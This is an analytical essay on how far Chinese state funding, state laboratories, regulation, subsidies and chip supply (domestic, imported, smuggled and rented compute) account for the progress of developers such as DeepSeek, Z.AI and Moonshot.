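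State-backed investors had a much larger part in the second round, which followed in October. The original account of who invested is The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gives the figures in its summary, *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
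| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent (10 billion), CATL and its chairman (10 billion), China Mobile (8 billion), Citic Securities (8 billion) |
| State-backed investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

Company records partly support the reported 27% state share of the round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found in the register that China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each had about 7.7% of the round, which together is more than half of that share. China Telecom is also in the register. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, says only that state money made up more than a fifth. Counts can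 differ because "state-backed" is a loose term for a listed broker or insurer.

State-backed investors supplied 27% of the money in the October round and 18.8% over both rounds, but their stake in DeepSeek is much smaller. The October investors came in through a partnership that holds 17.3% of the company, and 27% of that is a little under 5%. The national fund's earlier purchase adds about 0.2%. State-backed investors also did not gain much control. Liang manages the partnership, most outside investors have no vote, and some state investors reportedly stayed away because they would not invest through such a structure.

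The dates are evidence against crediting state investment for DeepSeek's rise. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 about a year and a half before its first disclosed state equity investment, and V4 two months before it. The AI fund could not have secretly paid for V3 and R1, because the ministries founded it only in January 2025, the month R1 was released. V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, is the first of DeepSeek's well-known models that could have benefited from state shareholders' investment, and by then they had contributed only 2% of one funding round.

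### Indirect support

Disclosed equity is a narrow definition of state support. DeepSeek was a private company that published no full accounts, so it may have received undisclosed grants or tax relief. It also benefited from things the state had provided for everyone, although the timing argument rules out several of these as well.

The Chinese state has long paid to educate the country's engineers, and this clearly contributed to DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University. More than 500 universities now offer degrees related to AI, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, many with money from the education ministry and the provinces. The new school curriculum in AI began only in spring 2025, so its pupils have not yet started working in laboratories. Compute vouchers were available while DeepSeek was developing V3, but they were small, and the company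 had little need of them or the national computing network because it had the computers of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund.

A protected home market may also have helped Chinese AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment points out that censorship and regulation kept most large Western competitors out of China, which let Chinese companies grow quickly. Much of the money Alibaba and ByteDance now spend on AI came from that market. DeepSeek gained less, because before R1 it had few customers and relied on its parent's earnings from trading.

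A supply of trained people is by far the most likely form of state help to DeepSeek before 2025. It probably explains much of why China has competitive developers at all. It does less to explain why the gap with American models closed so fast during 2024, because the supply of graduates did not change suddenly that year. American laboratories also hire people whose education and research governments paid for, many of them from China, so this shared advantage cannot account for much of the change in the gap.

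The programme records also do not explain what the engineers then did. Chan, lead author of "Full Stack", told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had each reduced the compute and memory needed for the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, by redesigning it. Z.AI and other Chinese developers adopted DeepSeek's version. DeepSeek, a private company, had paid for the research and published it, so its rivals benefited for free.

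Z.AI's finances look quite different from DeepSeek's. Investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put at least 1.8 billion yuan into Z.AI in March 2025, almost a year before it released GLM-5. The state money therefore came early enough to have helped Z.AI develop the model.

### The state's own laboratories

The state also founded laboratories that built large models, some of them well before ChatGPT. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have supported since 2018, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because it used only a fraction of its parameters for any one word, while GPT-3 used them all. In the same year, Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α,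 a model with up to 200 billion parameters, on Huawei's chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the InternLM series of open models since 2023.

These institutions are closely tied to companies. For example, the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017. American Affairs describes it as a "New R&D Institute", a type of laboratory that Chinese governments promote to connect research with business.

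The state laboratories started early, and one initially led in size, but private developers overtook them in capability. At every date in the comparison of capability scores from January 2025 to July 2026, the best Chinese model came from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The laboratories may have lacked money, or may have had other goals, such as open tools and getting domestic chips to work. A company with paying customers also has stronger reasons to keep improving one product.

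The laboratories' researchers have had more influence than the models they built there. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao project and was a founder of Z.AI. Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao and on Huawei's PanGu models, founded Moonshot in 2023. Two of China's seven leading developers thus have a founder who gained experience with very large models in a state-backed project, at a time when hardly any Chinese customer would have paid for such a model.

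This is the best, though limited, evidence that a state laboratory helped speed up frontier development. Z.AI dates from 2019, two years before Wu Dao, so the project did not create it. Yang had taken his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and might have learned to train large models anyway. Liang came to AI from finance. How much time Wu Dao saved Z.AI or Moonshot depends on what its researchers would have done in 2021 without it. Some of them would surely have struggled to get the chips for large experiments.

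### Where the state slowed developers down

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government did considerable damage to companies that now lead in AI. It stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, just before it was due. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive conduct, nearly a third of the amount it later put into the national AI fund. It investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after Didi listed in New York. State entities also took board seats at some technology companies.

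The Carnegie Endowment attributes Beijing's strict regulation partly to confidence. Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that the country had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, so strict rules seemed to carry little risk. The regulatory campaign probably delayed work on language models by making investors and managers cautious. It may also have moved some money and talent from shopping and delivery apps to harder technology, as Beijing wanted. Alibaba continued to develop AI chips throughout the campaign.

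The generative AI rules of 2023 were a more direct obstacle, even after regulators softened the April draft. Baidu, which had released its chatbot only to invited users, lobbied quietly against that draft. The planning agency, which has an interest in growth, was second among the seven bodies that signed the final version. Developers still had to meet detailed security requirements, and American Affairs says that such standards can require months of paperwork from smaller companies.

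Those months delay a product's launch more than the next model's training, because the final rules did not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public. A developer that launches late still loses revenue and information about how people use its model. The rules came when Chinese developers were slowest to catch up, taking 14 months to surpass GPT-4. American export controls were also new then, and most developers had only just begun to train such models, so nobody can say how many of the 14 months were due to the rules.

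Since R1, the authorities have restricted people and ownership. They have discouraged researchers from travelling to the United States, vetted DeepSeek's prospective investors and, in 2026, had Meta's purchase of Manus unwound. Manus makes AI agents, and its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. Reversing the sale kept its technology and engineers from an American company, but it also showed investors that they may be unable to sell a successful Chinese start-up to a foreign buyer. Listings in New York had already become impractical. With fewer ways to recover their money, investors will either demand better terms or stay out, which leaves young companies more dependent on state funds.

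### What the state's absence would have changed

Payment records show when money was paid and to whom, which is enough to reject some claims, such as the claim that state shareholders financed R1. They rarely show who would have paid instead, but DeepSeek's October round is an exception. The company first sought 50 billion yuan and raised its target at least twice, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, relays two reasons for the increase: the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and the fear that an AI bubble might burst. The round was oversubscribed. Excluding the state's 27%, it raised about 77 billion yuan, about 50% more than the original target. At most, then, state investors made a large round larger, and private investors would probably have bought some of the state's shares if it had stayed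 out.

State investors' share rose from 2% to 27% in four months because DeepSeek had become a sought-after investment. If state funds usually choose companies this way, the companies they back will have better models than the rest even where the money made no difference. To measure the effect of the money, an analyst needs to compare these companies with equally promising ones that state funds turned down.

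## Estimates of China's chip supply: domestic, bought, smuggled and rented

Funding speeds up a developer only if it buys something scarce, and what Chinese developers lack most is compute. The number of operations in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

so a run that would occupy 10,000 chips for two months would occupy 5,000 chips for four. A developer with too few chips can wait, settle for a smaller model, or run fewer of the small experiments that tell researchers what is worth trying at full scale. Its customers also compete with its researchers for chips. More efficient algorithms stretch the supply, as can distillation, but American developers can adopt efficient algorithms too and apply them to far more chips.

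Grey-market prices indicate how badly Chinese companies want more chips. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 per chip, though the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best.

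Analysts count the supply in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The H200 counts as about one, the newer B200 as 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, as 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips. For example, the H20 has so much fast memory that it may be better than an H100 at running trained models, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

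The table's figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the others come from ChinaTalk. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of shipments | Early 2026 |
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings | Early 2026, before any H200s arrived |
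| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Simulation based on court filings and press investigations | End of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on tenders and reports about data centres | Early 2026 |

These add up to about 3.05 million. ChinaTalk used a lower figure for smuggling and arrived at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds around 5 million.

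Two weak cross-checks give similar totals. A ChinaTalk colleague independently estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run, and also got 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of guessing. A reader of the first article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, a little below the roughly 2 million that the table implies for chips inside China. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000.

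### Chips made in China

The state finances the chip industry mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which was set up in 2014. Its third phase, founded in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The fund invests in contract chipmakers and in suppliers of memory and equipment. The fund's effect on output is hard to separate from that of export controls, which cut off foreign competitors and so gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for.

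Huawei's Ascend chips account for over three-quarters of the domestic total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supply the rest. Much of this "domestic" compute relies on foreign-made components. Huawei bought about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, in breach of export controls. According to The Decoder, this gave it over 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The Ascend 910B contains one die and the 910C two, so all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC could in principle have made them all. The fast memory came largely from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Chinese firms had stockpiled it before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

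Estimates of Huawei's output also differ widely. For 2024, Epoch AI cited a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, which would roughly double the stock of domestic compute in one year. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including dies already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. Even on Epoch's higher figure, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

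SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to replace the dies from TSMC as the stockpile runs out. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and the finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times to draw finer lines than one exposure allows. This is slower and costs more. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next chips.

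In December 2025 Reuters reported that a state-backed project had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Epoch expects no Chinese machines of this kind until after 2030. The project cannot have affected the models of 2025 and 2026. If it succeeds, it will be hard to attribute the success to the state or to foreign technology alone, because the state organised the work and the engineers learned their trade at ASML.

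Yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect, is a more immediate limit. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A escapes them with probability

e^(−AD)

so yield drops quickly as dies get larger. Epoch assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, come out sound. At the same defect density, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, and about 35% of those in its successor, the Ascend 950 (400 square millimetres). Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from blank wafer to finished Ascend, against about three at TSMC.

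SMIC should still be able to produce enough wafers. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend line needs at most 20,000 of those. Phone chips and Huawei's competitors also need some of the remaining capacity. One competitor, Cambricon, was aiming to produce 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

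The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor dies and feed them data. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to mass-produce it. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026, about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that suits only part of the work of running a model. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. An optimistic scenario puts the figure at 12 to 18 million for 2030. Chinese factories may therefore supply a great deal of compute eventually, but too late to explain how closely Chinese models have followed American ones so far.

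### Training on Huawei's chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cites the episode as evidence of how immature Huawei's software is.

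Training demands more of chips than running a finished model does, because thousands of them must exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the others. If a chip fails while running a finished model, another can take over. The Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, has half the arithmetic speed of an H100. If software also limited its utilisation to two-thirds of the H100's, a developer would need three 950DTs to match one H100.

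One failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody can train a large model on Ascend chips. PanGu-α was trained on them in 2021, though it was a much less demanding model. Huawei has since designed the 950 to support the style of programming that developers use for Nvidia chips. Epoch thinks Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve its software by reporting faults, much as American ones have helped Nvidia. The failure probably delayed DeepSeek, since 16 months passed between V3 and V4, but research problems or a general shortage of chips could explain the same gap.

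V4's compatibility with Huawei's hardware would be weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train it, because developers often adapt a finished model to several makes of chip, whatever they trained it on. DeepSeek also kept looking for Nvidia chips after V4 came out in April 2026. In July, officials told DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, according to a report by The Information, relayed by CNA.

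### Chips bought abroad, and Beijing's limits on buying them

American rules on what Nvidia may sell to China have changed almost every year. The controls of October 2022 stopped sales of the A100, then widely used for training. Nvidia replaced it with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. The American government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before the government blocked sales in April 2025.

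In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed its decision to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration wanted China to remain "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. Beijing wanted to avoid this dependence, so it restricted imports of the H20. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their existing orders.

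In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Under the terms that followed in January, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the chips had to pass tests in the United States, and a 25% tariff applied, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Chinese officials were meanwhile discussing whether to let the chips in, and that one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200.

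Beijing mostly kept H200 chips out of mainland China. By November 2026, about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources cited by CNA. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. The older H100 is valued at about $25,000 in the smuggling cases in Epoch's database. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters, or it booked the sales elsewhere, or the sources are wrong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China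 and given no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Beijing's limits on purchases are the clearest case of a state programme that slows developers down now to gain independence later. The usual argument for the limits is that domestic chipmakers need customers, both for revenue and to find faults in their software. The limits also keep companies from relying entirely on a supply that Washington can cut off, as it did in April 2025. But if a shortage of memory determines how many Ascends Huawei can make, keeping Nvidia out leaves developers with less compute without increasing Ascend production in the short run. The plan to allow some H200s for training suggests that officials know this and want to limit the damage to frontier models.

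The companies themselves would rather have Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card complies with export controls and performs about as well as the one the regulator told them to stop buying a year earlier. The companies want it mainly for running models. Nvidia has warned partners that they may receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

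### Smuggled chips

The first careful estimates of smuggling covered 2024. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS 2025). The median would account for about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. One counts chips allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain, based on indictments and press investigations. It excludes attempts known to have failed and gives a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported some 50,000 more chips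 than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch then guessed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. After discounting allegations that may be false or exaggerated, it arrived at a median estimate of 530,000. This estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any other input, and the evidence on chip smuggling is not enough to establish that rate.

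The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that never pass through dealers. It took both ranges from CNAS's work, which drew on press interviews. This method gave an estimate of 700,000. Epoch then averaged the simulated results of the two methods, with more weight on diversion, to reach its combined estimate of 660,000. The agreement between the methods is weaker support for that figure than it would be if their evidence were independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets.

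A single new case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation-based estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment became known.

Trade statistics can help estimate smuggling without relying on cases where someone was caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference was smuggled Nvidia servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents reached China through Malaysia. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices also classify goods differently and make mistakes.

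Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, because Nvidia doesn't service them. A company that buys a few hundred can probably manage without Nvidia's help, but keeping tens of thousands working together through a long training run is much harder.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully use chips abroad that it could not import. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 37,500 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The Alibaba and ByteDance cases are evidence against this. Delays between China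 and Malaysia also matter little when all the chips that have to work together are in Malaysia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Rented compute is the largest of the four sources and the least certain. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on the amount instead. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted those that cloud companies don't own and those that American AI developers use, which left about 9 million that anyone might rent. Reported Chinese rentals add up to 670,000, and she thinks the true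 figure is probably close to that.

The American government closed much of this route in November 2026. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, which is far too few for a frontier training run. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the effect on training will not be visible before 2027.

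### What more or fewer chips would change

Without the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in the table, China's total would fall by roughly 22%, from 3.05 million to 2.39 million. If the other sources are unchanged, the fall would be 11% at the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled chips and 40% at the high end. The actual loss would have been smaller, because companies that could not buy smuggled chips would have rented more abroad while that was legal.

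Lifting the limits on purchases would have a similar or larger effect, depending on which government lifted them. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the total would rise by about 20%. American licences reportedly allow 75,000 H200s per customer, so ten approved buyers could add 750,000, or 25%. If both governments dropped all restrictions, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips with the $35 billion they have offered for RTX cards. At about $40,000 each, that would pay for 875,000 Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the total would rise by about 70%. This assumes that Nvidia could supply the chips and that the buyers had data centres to put them in.

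Converting these percentages into months requires a growth rate. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If China's stock grew equally fast, losing 22% of it would set the country's compute back 3.2 months, and gaining 20% would move it forward 2.4 months. The effect on models would be smaller, since they also improve through better algorithms and data. If growth in compute accounted for half of all progress, losing the smuggled chips would add about a month and a half to the lag.

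That figure is for an average developer, but chips are not evenly spread. Dealers have described customers who order 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time, which is useful to a small company or a university but not enough to train a frontier model. If most smuggled chips go to such buyers, losing them would reduce the leading developers' compute by much less than 22%. If a few large clusters of smuggled chips went to DeepSeek or its main rivals, those companies could lose more than 22%.

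## Statistical studies of Chinese subsidies, state investment and talent schemes

Records of funds and chips show what resources Chinese developers had, but not whether state support made a company progress faster than it would have without it. Economists have tried to measure this with data on thousands of Chinese firms, and their results conflict. Facial recognition companies that won certain police contracts later released more commercial software, while listed companies that received more cash from the state became, if anything, slightly less productive. Few of these firms build language models. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, call systematic study of China's industrial policy "still in its infancy".

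### The selection problem

Governments do not hand out support at random. A fund manager looks for promising companies, and a mayor may rescue a local employer that is about to fail. When an analyst compares supported firms with the rest, the difference therefore has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the support + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose supported firms release 12 products on average and other firms release seven. If the supported firms would have released ten without help, the support added two products, and the other three in the gap of five come from the state's choice of firms. If the state had instead picked struggling firms that would have released only four, the support would have added eight, but the data would look the same.

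Studies of Innofund, a state fund for small technology companies, show how much results can depend on the method. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two of these studies. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched companies that had received grants with similar companies that had not. The recipients later filed more patents, sold more new products, exported more and became more productive. Wang, Li and Furman obtained the fund's internal records and used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants that only just qualified with those that only just missed. They found that grants did not help companies survive, patent or raise venture capital.

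The second result is more convincing because matching can only balance characteristics that appear in the data, and officials who read an application know things about the company that the data leave out. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off should be similar in those respects too. But this comparison covers only borderline applicants, and Innofund may have helped its strongest applicants more.

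### Police contracts and facial recognition

The most careful study of Chinese AI companies is about data rather than money. Facial recognition software is trained on images of faces, and the Chinese police have far more of these than any company. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that work for the police go on to make more commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial recognition firms and found that about 1,100 had won at least one contract. In one case, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

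Work on police systems could hinder a company's commercial products by taking up its engineers' time. It could also help them, because the company can train an algorithm on police video and reuse it in a product for shops.

A government contract also brings money, prestige and connections. To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared contract winners with each other. They counted a firm's first police contract as data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per head than the median at the time, and as data-scarce otherwise. There were 387 firms with data-rich contracts and 532 with data-scarce ones. The estimate is

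effect of extra data = change in releases after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

after allowing for permanent differences between firms and for changes over time that affected all of them.

Firms with data-rich contracts had released about one more commercial product than the others a year after the contract. After three years the difference was 1.9 products, or 20% of what firms had released before their contracts. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.9. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so work for the police did not displace commercial work.

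Selection could have biased the estimate, because winners of data-rich contracts were older, had almost twice as much capital ($35 million against $20 million) and had already released more software. These gaps would not matter if they were constant, but they would bias the estimate if the stronger firms were also growing faster. Beraja and colleagues found no significant difference in growth before the contracts. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for age, capital, earlier investment and earlier software. It also held up when they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a firm's home province, where political connections are likely to matter most. To test whether the prestige of winning a contract explained the result, they looked only at subsidiaries of groups that had already won one, and still found an effect.

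These checks can't remove every weakness in the design. The researchers knew how many cameras were near a police department, but not what data the company received. They counted products but had only limited evidence on quality, and their program for sorting software by type of customer was right 72% of the time. The estimated benefit also rises unevenly, falling from 1.0 product after a year to 0.5 after 18 months before climbing again. Firms with contracts may also gain partly at the expense of others. If they get data that newcomers cannot, fewer newcomers may enter the industry, and its total output would then rise by less than the estimate suggests.

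*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition technology. The benefit to commercial software was probably a side effect of surveillance, since the police were not buying the technology to promote AI. Selection is also less of a concern because the timing of some purchases depended on protests, not on how promising the supplier was.

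### State venture capital

State investment funds do try to choose promising firms, so selection bias is harder to deal with. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds between 2000 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into other funds first. The researchers followed it through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of it to companies that make a product or provide a service. They found that $184 billion was invested in 9,623 AI firms.

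The study defines AI firms very broadly. It searched company registrations for terms such as "machine learning", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million companies. A firm that automates warehouses would count, so the $184 billion is a poor guide to what the state has spent on anything like a language model.

At the time of investment, the companies that private funds chose had released three times as much AI software, on average, as those that government funds chose. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their software by around 500%, a larger percentage than the privately backed companies, but the privately backed companies still had more software in total. Percentage growth favours companies that start with less software. A company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400%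 despite adding more than twice as many.

The same study contains evidence that funds select firms for qualities not recorded in the data. Companies backed by funds from their own region looked much like those backed by funds from elsewhere, but went on to produce significantly more software. This was true of both government and private funds. The researchers take this as a sign that local funds can spot potential. If so, some of these companies would have grown quickly without the investment, so it did not cause all of their growth. Local funds may also have given their companies more help.

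Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 also had private investors, and government money came first in about 71% of the cases examined. Private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. The difference was largest for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that investors learn something from the state's choice, perhaps that a company fits with future policy. But the 71% excludes companies that attracted no private investors after the state had invested. Private investors who followed the state may also have taken their money from other AI companies, in which case the industry as a whole gains less.

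At DeepSeek, by contrast, private money came first. The researchers warn that the evidence does not yet show whether government venture capital earns enough to justify its cost, or whether it works better than other policies.

### Cash subsidies and Made in China 2025

Since 2007, companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. Branstetter, Li and Ren collected these disclosures up to 2018, by which time the annual total had risen from $4 billion to $29 billion. They compared the subsidies with each firm's total factor productivity (TFP), which they estimated separately for each industry from

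log(sales) = a + b·log(workers) + c·log(assets) + d·log(materials) + residual

The residual is the firm's productivity. It is positive if the firm sells more than other firms in its industry would with the same workers, assets and materials.

Subsidies went to slightly less productive firms, and those firms' productivity was slightly lower afterwards. The estimates imply that a firm whose subsidies doubled for three years in a row would end up about 2% less productive. Grants labelled as support for research and innovation had no significant effect on productivity and did not raise spending on research. The clearest positive result was a small, possibly temporary, increase in employment.

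These figures do not establish that subsidies do harm, and are better suited to ruling out large gains from cash. The analysis in effect compares each firm with itself at other times, which removes permanent differences between firms. But officials may give more to a firm when it runs into trouble, and its productivity would then fall after a subsidy even if the money had softened the fall. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive for this reason. There was also hardly any unsubsidised group to compare with, because 94% of the annual records show a subsidy.

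The same researchers' interviews with managers and consultants suggest why the label on a grant makes so little difference. Many companies hire brokers who know which programmes are open, fill in the forms and take a percentage of the money. A company can collect an innovation grant this way without changing its plans. It can also spend the grant on research it would have paid for anyway and spend the savings on something else.

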